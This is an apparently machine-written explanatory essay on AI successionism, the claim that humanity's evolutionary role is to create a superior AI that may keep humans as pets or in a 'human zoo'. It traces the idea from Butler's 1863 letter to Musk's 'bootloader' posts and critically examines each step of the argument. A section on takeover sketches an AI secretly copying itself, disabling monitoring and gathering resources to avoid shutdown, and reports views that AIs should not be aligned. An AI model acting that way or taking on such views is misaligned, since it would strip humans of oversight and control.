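# Is it humanity's evolutionary role to create a smarter successor, and would humans then be kept in an artificial environment?

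## What exactly is being claimed?

Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, has for more than a decade likened humanity to a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. As Ginevra Davis explains in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026), a bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts, prepares the system and loads the main program. It may stay on the disk afterwards, but it has no more work to do. If the metaphor holds, Davis writes, bringing a superintelligence into existence is "our primary purpose as a species".

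The metaphor combines a theory about humanity's purpose with a prediction about what will happen to humans after they create a successor. Defining a few terms will help keep the two separate.

*Superintelligence* means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A *successor* is an AI that replaces humanity as the most capable and powerful kind of being. In principle, a superintelligence that stayed under human direction would not be a successor. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes a symposium where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued for that arrangement. He wanted AI to be "just a tool for us", and the organiser told him that most people in the room disagreed.

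*Alignment* means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers want or what humanity wants, which may differ. The computer scientist Stuart Russell considers this the central challenge of advanced AI (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*). A *moral patient* is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A dog is one on most views, and a thermostat is not. Nobody has settled whether an AI could be one. The answer matters because nothing the successor achieves can be good *for* it unless it is a moral patient.

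### The argument in five steps

Few people who hold the view set out their argument in order, but the pieces they offer fit together like this:

1. Evolution tends towards greater intelligence.
2. Humans can now produce the next step, an intelligence greater than their own.
3. Producing it is therefore humanity's role.
4. Humans ought to fulfil that role.
5. The result would be better than a future led by humans.

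Steps 1 and 2 are factual, so evidence can count for or against them. The physicist Guillaume Verdon holds a sweeping version of step 1. He founded effective accelerationism, a movement for building advanced AI as fast as possible, and according to Vox he describes it as having faith in the universe's drive towards increasingly intelligent systems. For step 2, David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, uses a scheme from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In this scheme, trees and insects behave more or less as their genes determine, humans can also learn and pass on what they learn, and machine life could go further by rewriting its own software and replacing its own hardware. Shapiro, who used to believe the whole argument but no longer does, adds that there is no scientific or engineering reason why humans must stay ahead of machines. That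 seems right, but Tegmark's scheme only sorts kinds of life by how much of themselves they can change, which isn't evidence that evolution pushes life from one kind to the next.

Step 3, the *role claim*, is an interpretation. Two people could agree on every fact about how humans evolved and what they can build, and still disagree about whether building a smarter successor is what humans are *for*. The "therefore" needs a further premise, such as that a species' function is to produce whatever it next becomes able to produce. Humans have also become able to produce nuclear weapons and plastic, but hardly anyone concludes that producing them is humanity's role.

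Steps 4 and 5 are both moral claims, but step 4 asserts a duty, while step 5, the *value claim*, only compares two futures. Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the symposium, argues for both. As Shapiro reads him, he holds that humans have a duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside. In support of step 5, the talk Samuel heard described consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that carries it for now, and Faggella asked whether AI might carry it much further. He calls such an AI a "worthy successor", defined in an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society as one that "you would gladly prefer" to determine the future path of life.

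That definition does not depend on evolution. People could prefer the worthy successor without thinking that evolution has a direction, or be sure that it has one and find the destination horrible. In two posts, Musk described humanity's place in much the same way but judged it differently. In 2014 he hoped that humans were not just a bootloader. In October 2026, in a post that Émile Torres reproduces in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition" for a bootloader.

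The duty claim and the value claim don't imply each other either. A mother may believe that the neighbours would bring up her child better than she will, but it doesn't follow that she ought to give them the child. Conversely, Verdon calls effective accelerationism a "meta-religion", and a believer could feel bound to serve the cosmic process, much as religious people feel bound to obey God, without first checking that the outcome is better than the alternatives. Some people attach conditions. The astronomer Martin Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new, designed form of intelligence, but in *Martin Rees*, his interview with Faggella, the case for stepping aside depends on whether the successors are conscious.

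Short phrases tend to hide the differences between these claims. Tegmark recalls that Google's co-founder Larry Page, at a 2015 birthday party for Musk, called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, a remark repeated in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Calling it "natural" is a factual claim and calling it "desirable" is a moral one, and neither is evidence for the other. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), an essay on how such ideas spread, predicts that new ideologies will present the replacement of humanity as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable. Calling it "inevitable" is a third kind of claim, a prediction, and people often predict things they dread.

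There is also a weaker claim that can pass for step 5. Richard Sutton, an AI researcher who has won the Turing Award, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that people should avoid a feeling of entitlement that comes from having been here first. If he is right, humans have no special claim on the future. It would take a separate argument to show that an AI has a better one. (Sutton also said, in the same conversation, that he wanted any change to be voluntary rather than imposed on people.)

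### What becomes of the humans

None of the five steps establishes what happens to people once the successor exists. Neither does the metaphor, since a bootloader can sit unused on a disk for years. One possibility is a *human zoo*, an environment that a more powerful intelligence designs and maintains for the humans who survive under its power, whether for their good or for its own purposes. Those survivors are *kept humans*, and the AI decides the conditions of their lives.

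The human zoo is a forecast, and people who make it don't necessarily want it to come true. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big labs and expects a superintelligence to rule everyone permanently, benevolently if all goes well. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, though he feared extinction more. Teslo likes it even less than he does, and thinks a life as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation that others direct is much closer to a dystopia than to a utopia.

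Other people welcome a successor and would accept humanity's disappearance. Over drinks after the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be okay if humans did not survive. The researcher reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on because developers had trained the AIs on human text. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an exchange in which a journalist asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

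The forecast affects the argument only at step 5, which compares whole futures and so must take into account how humans would fare under the successor. It doesn't affect step 3, because a role can end badly for whoever has it. Pacific salmon, for example, die soon after they spawn, but biologists still say that the journey upriver is for spawning.

### Successionism, handover and takeover

*Successionism* is the view that AI should take humanity's place, even if that leaves humans worse off or extinct. The researcher at the symposium who was content for humanity to survive as training data clearly holds this view.

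In a *handover*, people deliberately give governing power to AI because they believe this serves human interests. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a constitutional amendment that allows an AI to run for president of the United States. In the 2028 election, a perfectly aligned future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, runs against four human politicians. It cannot lie, has no self-interest, and offers policies closer to the voter's own than any rival's. Electing it would be a handover. Alexander's other cases range from a weak form, in which armies of AI soldiers are loyal to democracy rather than to any leader, to a strong form, in which people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit.

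*Takeover* is AI gaining control without human consent. Suppose a company sets an AI to run its data centres, and the AI secretly copies itself elsewhere, disables the monitoring and gathers resources until nobody can shut it down. Chin and colleagues observe that most writing about "loss of control" concerns scenarios like this, in which a capable AI with the wrong goals seizes power. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, humans could lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupted the things people depend on, such as the food supply.

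Press coverage mixes up succession, handover and takeover. Samuel defines successionists as wanting to "hand over the world" to AI even if that means extinction, and Alexander complains that critics lump people like him in with them. Alexander's reason for handover is that a good AI government might serve people better than politicians do. Anyone who favours handover for that reason would have to withdraw support on learning that humans would suffer under it, while a successionist would not. The line between handover and takeover is less clear because it depends on whose consent counts. If a few thousand people in AI companies and governments hand over power on everyone's behalf, the rest may reasonably call it a takeover.

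Torres objects to the word "successionism". *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026) argues that the term draws attention to one way of replacing humanity and hides another, which is more common in Silicon Valley. In this other view, the world's new rulers would be people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds into computers. They would be extensions of humanity, whereas engineers would build the successionist's AI from scratch, but the biological species would be replaced in both cases. One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In a 2017 blog post that The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* discusses, Altman wrote that humans could either be the biological bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade into an evolutionary side branch, or work out what a successful merge looks like. Altman presented the merge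 as the way to avoid being a bootloader, but Torres thinks it would lead to much the same result.

Torres is right that the word covers only part of the subject, although Samuel's article does distinguish those at the symposium who hoped to upgrade humanity from those who hoped to leave it behind. The further charge, that the people who want to merge are "pro-extinctionists", is weaker. Torres accepts that one can want posthumans to exist and also want ordinary humans to live on beside them, and calls this the coexistence view. But Torres argues that coexistence could not last, since ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources. That may be so, but people who wrongly predict that coexistence would last have not endorsed extinction. The objection is still relevant to the human zoo, because anyone who declined to upload would be living under far more capable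 beings, and it might make little difference to them whether those beings had started out as software or as humans.

### Why people now treat this as practical

AI systems already do a growing part of the work of building better AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks investigating this inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because of AI. Staff who use the strongest internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, though that figure comes from interviews and informal polls. Human researchers still run the process, and METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important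 contributions to training on its own, according to the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The next stage would be recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without human help. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts RSI less than a year away, but says the estimates could be wrong. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI does much worse on messy real work than on benchmark tasks, and where progress between June and October fell well short of the influential forecasts. Naam had little data from Anthropic and METR looked only at Anthropic, so both may be right about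 what they measured. Autonomous AI agents had caused several widely reported hacking incidents earlier in the year, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

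## Who has argued this since 1863, and what did they expect to happen to humans?

The idea that humans are building their own successor is about eighty years older than the electronic computer. *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, wrote the letter and signed it "Cellarius".

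### Butler's letter

In *Darwin among the Machines*, Butler presented machines as a new kingdom of life. Plants had developed out of minerals, animals had followed plants, and now a mechanical kingdom was developing alongside them. He traced its development from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world, and noted that animals and plants had changed much more slowly. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of such ideas, highlights his next point, that engineers kept giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power". Butler thought this power would do for machines what intellect had done for people, and concluded that we "are ourselves creating our own successors".

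Butler also thought the successors would be better than us. They would feel no jealousy or avarice and have no guilty conscience, and humans would look up to them. This is an early form of the value claim, although Butler assumed without argument that the machines would have minds.

Butler expected humans to become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and to be "probably better off" domesticated than in their present wild state. He thought the machines would treat humans kindly because they would depend on them, just as people, on the whole, treat their livestock well because they depend on it. Machines would need humans to fuel them, mend them and above all build more of them. Butler recognised that this dependence might end, since machines already helped to make other machines and might one day reproduce without human help, but he gave no reason why they would stay kind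 after that.

In the last paragraph of his 1863 letter, Butler called for war on the machines. He wrote that anyone who wished the human species well should destroy every machine at once, and that if people replied that this was impossible, it proved their servitude had already begun. He was the first person to predict a comfortable life for humans under the machines, and he wanted to prevent it. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this, since he also looks forward in the letter to "a fertile union between two steam engines". Two years later, in the same newspaper, he argued something close to the opposite, that machines are extra limbs for the people who use them. He used both ideas in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed most of their machinery for fear that it would overtake them.

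Later writers imagined other outcomes. In George Eliot's sketch "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879), a character fears that unconscious machines able to repair and reproduce themselves will crowd humans out entirely. The physicist J. D. Bernal wrote of a human zoo in 1929. Alan Turing applied Butler's idea to computers in a 1951 talk. He said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should then expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*, but he did not say what would happen to the people.

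### Pets and mind children

The most quoted version of the pet comparison comes from Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT. In a November 1970 *Life* article by Brad Darrach about a robot named Shakey, Minsky predicts that if computers ever got control, humans would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and that with luck they "might decide to keep us as pets". The evidence that he said this is fairly weak. People who quote the remark seem to rely on Darrach alone, and Minsky maintained that the article had misquoted him on its other famous forecast, a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, the science journalist John Horgan recalls that a former associate of Minsky's pleaded with him in 1993 not to take advantage of Minsky's taste for outrageous remarks, and to use nothing that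 Minsky would not say three times. The pets line is best treated as something a magazine reported, possibly a joke, and it came with no supporting argument.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the same comparison. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* (2026) reprints his remark that he could imagine a time "when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans", under a headline that calls it a warning. People usually trace the line to a 1987 interview in *Omni* magazine. It often appears with a second half in which Shannon says he is rooting for the machines, which, if genuine, means he welcomed the prospect.

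Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described how the change would happen. His book *Mind Children* (1988) borrows a theory of the origin of life from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, in which clay crystals were the first things to reproduce and evolve. Some crystals came to use carbon molecules, which became better at copying themselves than the crystals were and eventually carried on without the clay. Moravec thought that culture was now displacing DNA in the same way. People already pass on knowledge outside their genes, but human bodies are still needed to keep it going. Machines that could maintain and improve themselves would end that need, and human DNA would no longer be necessary.

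In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec expected humans to benefit from the machines' labour for a time and then, like aged parents, to "silently fade away". He thought little would be lost because the machines could remember almost everything about us. Anyone who wanted to go with them could stay awake while a robot surgeon read their brain layer by layer and replaced each layer with a simulation. This picture relies heavily on calling the machines our "children". Parents can accept that their children will outlive them partly because they were going to die anyway, but a species does not die of old age. In the book, humans fade away because they lose a competition.

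Moravec also put dates on his forecast. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he drew what he called a loose parallel with human evolution. He considered industrial machinery without computers about as flexible as a single-celled organism, and compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. He expected a thousandfold increase in computing power within the decade to bring reptile-like senses and movement, and robots that learned like mammals to come over the next half century. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, when they could execute 100 trillion instructions a second. When he wrote, a new $1,600 laptop could execute a little over 500 million.

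By then Minsky had taken up the phrase "mind children" himself. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, began with the complaint that bodies wear out and brains learn slowly. He cited memory experiments by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, in which nobody stored more than about two bits a second. Someone who kept that up for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would learn some three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky therefore expected people to replace worn-out organs, then find ways to improve their brains, and eventually replace their brains using nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules). He answered his title question with a yes, but the robots who inherit the earth in his essay are people who have changed, or their children. That would leave no humans to be kept as pets, except perhaps those who refused these changes.

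Minsky's last lines come close to saying that creating a smarter successor is humanity's evolutionary role. He wrote that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the struggle of evolution, and that "our job" is to see that their work does not end in waste. This added a task for humans to the successor that Butler and Moravec had predicted. But he did not explain how creatures without any plans could have left us a task, or why a long future for people with ordinary brains would count as waste.

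### War, or a garden

Hugo de Garis expected the worst harm to come from other humans. He was an Australian-born researcher who tried to build artificial brains in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he forecast a war over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects, short for artificial intellects. The Cosmists, who believe almost as a religion that creating such beings is humanity's destiny, would fight the Terrans, who want to forbid it because nobody can guarantee that artilects would treat humans any better than humans treat mosquitoes. As the technology came closer, the Terrans would decide that they had to strike first, and the Cosmists would arm themselves in advance. De Garis estimated that billions would die, based on the death tolls of past wars and the weapons he expected in the later twenty-first century.

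He counted himself, with misgivings, among the Cosmists. He is unusual in this history because he wanted the successor even though he expected the attempt to kill more people than any previous event. The weakest part of his forecast is its assumption that neither side would settle for delay or a partial ban.

James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep the Earth fit for life, was at the other extreme. In *Novacene* (2019), he argued that the cosmos had begun to understand itself through humans and that electronic beings would carry that understanding further. He called these beings cyborgs, although he meant wholly electronic ones, and he expected them to design and improve themselves. He suggested that they might think 10,000 times faster than humans, roughly the margin by which he thought humans outpace plants, and so might watch us much as a gardener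 watches a garden grow.

Lovelock did not expect the cyborgs to fight us, because they too would need a planet that was not too hot. Living things help keep the Earth cool, so the cyborgs would have a motive to protect the living world. Butler's reasoning was similar, but it relied on the machines' need for fuel and repairs rather than for a cool climate. Forests and algae do most of the cooling by living things, however, so it is much less clear that the cyborgs would have a reason to keep humans as well.

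### Page, Musk and the Labradors

People who fund and run AI companies took up the argument at a birthday party for Elon Musk in California's Napa Valley. Larry Page, then a friend of Musk's, accused him of "speciesism", a word that philosophers of animal rights use for discrimination based on species alone. Max Tegmark, who was there, gives the fullest account of the quarrel in his book *Life 3.0*. In it, Page says the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free rather than try to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Page replied that Musk was treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon rather than carbon.

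Most accounts put the party in 2015, but Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Page does not seem to have given his own version in public, so we know his view through people who disagreed with him or were at least uneasy. In Tegmark's telling, the charge of speciesism doesn't answer Musk's question. A person can give a digital mind's interests the same weight as a human's and still want to know whether humans would survive. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that Page and Richard Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that this ought to be a crime. When the interviewer asked what he would outlaw, he said efforts to build AI systems that could overpower humans and had self-interest by design.

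Musk's position has moved. Ginevra Davis traces his worry to a 2012 meeting with Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind. Musk said a Mars colony would preserve humanity if something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow the colonists there. Two years later Musk posted that he hoped humans were not just a bootloader, but that it was "increasingly probable" they were.

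In March 2015 Elon Musk compared humans to pet Labradors in a conversation with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Snyder (2015), writing in Fortune, reported this as a warning that superintelligent robots will keep humans as pets. The exchange, quoted in *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like 'labradors'* (2015), is less clear. Musk said "we won't be like a pet Labrador if we're lucky", which could mean either that we might escape becoming pets or that becoming pets is the best we can hope for. He then called the Labrador the friendliest of creatures. Tyson said that the machines would domesticate us, get rid of the violent humans and breed the docile ones, and Musk agreed. Musk's own example was a machine told to find out what makes people happy. It might conclude that it should kill everyone who is unhappy, or capture people and inject dopamine and serotonin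 into their brains.

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak asked in the same month whether humans would be gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on. By June he had stopped worrying, Snyder reports, because he had decided that machines that clever would know they had to keep nature, which includes humans. Musk was not reassured, and in April 2025 he repeated that humanity increasingly appeared to be a bootloader, this time without adding that he hoped it wasn't.

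Then, in October 2026, Musk said that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for a bootloader. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a recasting of his old warning and notes that he still talked about the dangers. Two weeks later he told Isaacson on a podcast that humans could not stay in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he hoped the AI would be "nice to us". He also wanted people to publish fewer dystopian stories, since AI systems learn from what is online, and suggested stories that show AI as a friendly assistant or a gardener. Lovelock also used the image of a gardener, though Musk gave no sign of having taken it from him.

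It is still hard to tell what he expects to happen to humans. In a Tablet magazine interview, reported on 1 December in Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026), he suggested that humans could be a safeguard against a hostile superintelligence. He also wanted developers to build American values such as freedom of thought into AI. It is difficult to see how people who have lost control could be much of a safeguard unless the AI let them. Building in values at least addresses the problem while humans can still act.

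By Musk's own account, this point may be close. On 22 November, two days after the announcement that an Anthropic researcher and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, he posted that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. He did not say which model he meant, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions and that robots cannot match what an untrained eight-year-old can do. LeCun's examples are physical tasks, so they don't settle whether an AI has passed humans in intellectual ones. But they count against Moravec's progression from reptile to mammal to human, because AI helped solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics before robots could move about as competently as a child.

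### "The Silicon Man"

In an essay that Arena Magazine published on 20 March 2026, Davis asks what would follow if Musk's bootloader metaphor were true. She writes that it would give humanity its purpose and leave us one last job, "to sit back and watch the show". A real bootloader has a purpose because a programmer wrote it to start a computer. Davis names nobody who designed humanity, so the metaphor assumes a purpose and cannot be evidence for one.

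Davis says more about humans' standing than their survival, and leaves open what happens to them once the superintelligence is running. She says they would not get the future Silicon Valley promised, with flying cars and space colonies. Digital minds would hold most of the resources and decide where things went, for reasons people could not follow. Any remaining humans would feel marginalised, and Davis thinks they would be right to. Carbon-based life would become "a small footnote in the cosmic story". She finds it ironic that Musk is the one announcing this, since he has probably done more than anyone alive to bring that older future of flying cars and space colonies closer.

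Davis also argues that probably nothing can make superintelligence go well for humanity, because a superintelligence will by definition act in ways that people cannot conceive of, let alone counter in advance. But people can sometimes predict a system's aim without predicting its actions. Nobody can predict the next move of a chess program far stronger than they are, but anyone can predict that it will try to win, because its makers built it to. Nobody yet knows whether engineers can set a superintelligence's aims as reliably, and the definition of superintelligence does not settle the question. Davis also reads Musk's 2025 post as a sign that he had finally given up, though his talk of building values into AI suggests that he had not entirely done so.

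Davis also detects wonder in the 2025 post, at a cosmic process in which humanity has a small but essential part. She says being a bootloader need not be bad, since people "bootload" for each other all the time, as the immigrants who arrived at Ellis Island did. The comparison is attractive, but it leaves out what made the immigrants' sacrifice reasonable. Most of them chose to go, hoped for a better life themselves, and were doing it for children they loved and could expect to look after them in old age.

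### The New York symposium, and how common the view is

Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on a "worthy successor" at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The organisers admitted Sigal Samuel on condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and her article about it appeared in Vox on 28 May 2026. The successionists she met go further than Page did. They believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so they think it wrong to restrain them or even to align them with human values, which most AI companies say they are trying to do. Faggella told his listeners it was silly to try to keep humanity in its present form. He said they could either tie their moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions", and the audience applauded loudly.

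Butler and Moravec thought machines would outcompete humans. Faggella raises the new question of whether machines would be better carriers of consciousness and value. He also allows that humans may go extinct, a worse fate than Butler expected.

Samuel writes that this "is not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. She gives her evidence in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the shorter newsletter version of her article. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy, came to the symposium. The investor Marc Andreessen listed thinkers from effective accelerationism, Guillaume Verdon's movement, among his "patron saints". Sam Altman posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put the movement's abbreviation in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's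 company.

This shows that powerful people know of the idea and that some of them like associating with its supporters, but it is weaker evidence that they believe it. Samuel and Brad Carson also attended the symposium, and Carson argued against its theme. Verdon has written that his movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", but the movement also advocates building technology fast, and an investor can want that without wanting humanity replaced. Tan invested in a company that is trying to make very efficient computers, and Altman's post reads as banter. Altman has since written that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The Nation interprets that as an attempt to calm people after AI-related layoffs. Perhaps it was, but he evidently thought the public would dislike the idea of being replaced.

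Faggella appears to agree about the public. He told Carson that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the view is also a minority one among AI developers. It argues that people who build something they think may be dangerous need a story in which they are still the heroes, and it calls successionism a "less common" story than, for example, the idea that it is better for the good guys to build AI first. None of these sources counted how many people hold the view. A survey that asked AI researchers whether they would accept human extinction for the sake of a better successor would be far more informative than a guest list.

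Reports about handover can also make successionism look more common than it is. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the report, along with a company slide from several years earlier that describes a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Obsolete still argues that building machines able to replace people is itself a decision that nobody voted for. That may be a fair complaint about consent, but it doesn't show that the people in the Axios report are successionists.

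The table sets out each author's ground and the fate they expected for humans.

| Author | Date | Ground | Expected human fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | 1863 | Machines develop far faster than living things | Kind domestication, unless people destroy the machines first |
| Minsky | 1970 (as reported) | None given | Pets, with luck |
| Shannon | 1987 | None given | Like dogs |
| Moravec | 1988 | Culture will no longer need DNA | Fade away, or copy their minds into machines |
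| Minsky | 1994 | Evolution's work must not go to waste | Become the robots |
| de Garis | 2005 | For Cosmists, building godlike minds is human destiny | Billions die in a war; artilects may kill the rest |
| Musk | 2014–2026 | At first only a fear; later, spreading superintelligence counts as success | Loss of control, and a hope that AI is kind |
| Page | 2015 (or 2013) | Digital life is the next step in cosmic evolution | "Good", without details |
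| Lovelock | 2019 | The cosmos comes to understand itself | Live on, watched like plants in a garden |
| Faggella | 2025 | AI may carry consciousness further | Possibly extinction |
| Davis | 2026 | The bootloader metaphor, if true | Marginal, if they survive |

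## Does evolution have a direction, and can it give a species a role?

The argument for building a successor works only if evolution tends towards greater intelligence and that tendency makes it humanity's job to produce the next intelligence. Butler, Moravec and Minsky all treated machines or robots as the next stage of life, but none explained what would push evolution in that direction.

### Is there a drive towards intelligence?

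The cleverest animals alive today are far more intelligent than anything that lived a billion years ago, when nothing had a brain. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould did not dispute this, but he denied that any drive lay behind it. As Gould (2001) argued in *The Pattern of Life's History*, a drive towards complexity would have been remarkably slow, since for five-sixths of life's history there were only single-celled creatures. (That is fairly weak evidence by itself, because a drive could have been held up by something else, such as a lack of oxygen for large bodies.)

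Gould's main argument, which he set out in an article for Scientific American, starts from the claim that chemistry and physics make life begin beside a "left wall", the lowest complexity a living thing can have. Some lineages later become more complex. Many become simpler, as tapeworms did when they lost their guts, but the change doesn't stand out because simple organisms already fill that range. Gould compared the process to a drunkard staggering about outside a bar. The drunkard can't walk through the wall of the bar, so he eventually ends up in the gutter on the other side of the pavement without ever aiming for it.

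Suppose that at each step a lineage is equally likely to become one unit more complex or one unit simpler, and bounces back whenever it reaches the wall. The average lineage is about 8 units from the wall after 100 steps and about 80 units away after 10,000. The most complex of a thousand lineages will be much further out, but lineages are still most common right beside the wall. If 51 steps in 100 go towards complexity instead, the average lineage is about 200 units out after 10,000 steps, and hardly any remain near the wall.

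If a drive toward complexity acted on all lineages, there should be no simple organisms left, but bacteria are still the most common form of life. In the 1990s, the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea looked for a drive more directly by comparing the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors, and found no general tendency toward more complex backbones. Miconi (2008) reviewed the wider debate in *Evolution and Complexity* and concluded that there is an "arrow of complexity", but that it is most reasonably interpreted as a passive trend.

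Critics have two replies. *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity* objects that Gould treats complexity as something organisms wandered into, not something natural selection produced. But Gould said he knew of no way to build well-adapted structures except by natural selection. Selection could account for every gain and loss in complexity, and the overall pattern would still look like a drunkard's walk if the gains and losses roughly balanced across lineages. The second reply is harder to dismiss. Some theorists accept the passive trend but think that driven processes add to it, as Chorost (2012) reports in *The ascent of life*. For example, predators and prey might push each other to become cleverer while bacteria carry on as before. Such a local drive would fit the evidence about bacteria.

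Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who studied the same early animal fossils that Gould made famous, argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that something like human intelligence was bound to evolve. Gould, by contrast, thought that humans would almost certainly not appear if the history of life ran again from the start. Conway Morris inferred from convergence, in which separate lineages evolve the same solution, that there are only a few good ways to survive and that evolution repeatedly produces them. For example, octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently. Crows and apes both make tools, although their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago.

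Convergence is good evidence that many lineages can evolve cleverness. It is much weaker evidence that they can evolve the intelligence to build computers, which has evolved only once. Australia was cut off from other continents for tens of millions of years, and none of its animals developed anything like human technology before people arrived. Even if Conway Morris is right, his argument gives us reason to expect more creatures like crows, apes and people. It can't show that those creatures will tend to build machines that replace them, because we have no second case to compare with ours.

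A third theory, of major evolutionary transitions, set out by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry in 1995, looks more like a ladder. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they defined the transitions mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information, and added that things which could once reproduce alone can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. For example, two microbes, a bacterium and an archaeon, merged to form the complex cell, and such cells later joined together as animals and plants. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight transitions in nearly four billion years. The eighth on the original list was human language, and AI may seem like the natural ninth.

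But the people who drew up the list thought the transitions could easily not have happened and that there might never be another, as *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) explains. Many biologists have since dropped language from the list, because people who talk to each other still reproduce as individuals. The remaining transitions have no special connection with intelligence. Oak trees and mushrooms descend from the same merged cell as we do, and their ancestors also became multicellular, but they never evolved neurons.

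All three theories are compatible with a weak version of step 1, that the most intelligent species on Earth will probably be more intelligent in the distant future than in the distant past. This is like predicting that someone will one day run a faster marathon. It gives no reason to expect that a particular species will become more intelligent than any before it, or will produce whatever does.

### What gives something a function?

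Even a strong evolutionary tendency towards intelligence would not show that humans have the function of producing it. Rainwater tends to run down to the sea, but reaching the sea is not a raindrop's function. Showing that a tendency gives humans a role requires an account of how anything in nature comes to have a function, and philosophers have developed two main ones.

Larry Wright proposed the first in 1973, defining a thing's function as whatever it does that explains why it is there. In 1984, Ruth Millikan worked out a detailed historical version, in which a trait's function is what earlier copies of the trait did that caused them to be reproduced. If they were reproduced through natural selection, the trait has a *selected function*, which is what it does that explains why natural selection kept it.

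In 1975 Robert Cummins offered the rival account, which ignores history. An investigator picks a system and something it can do, then explains how its parts make that possible. Each part's function is whatever it contributes to that ability.

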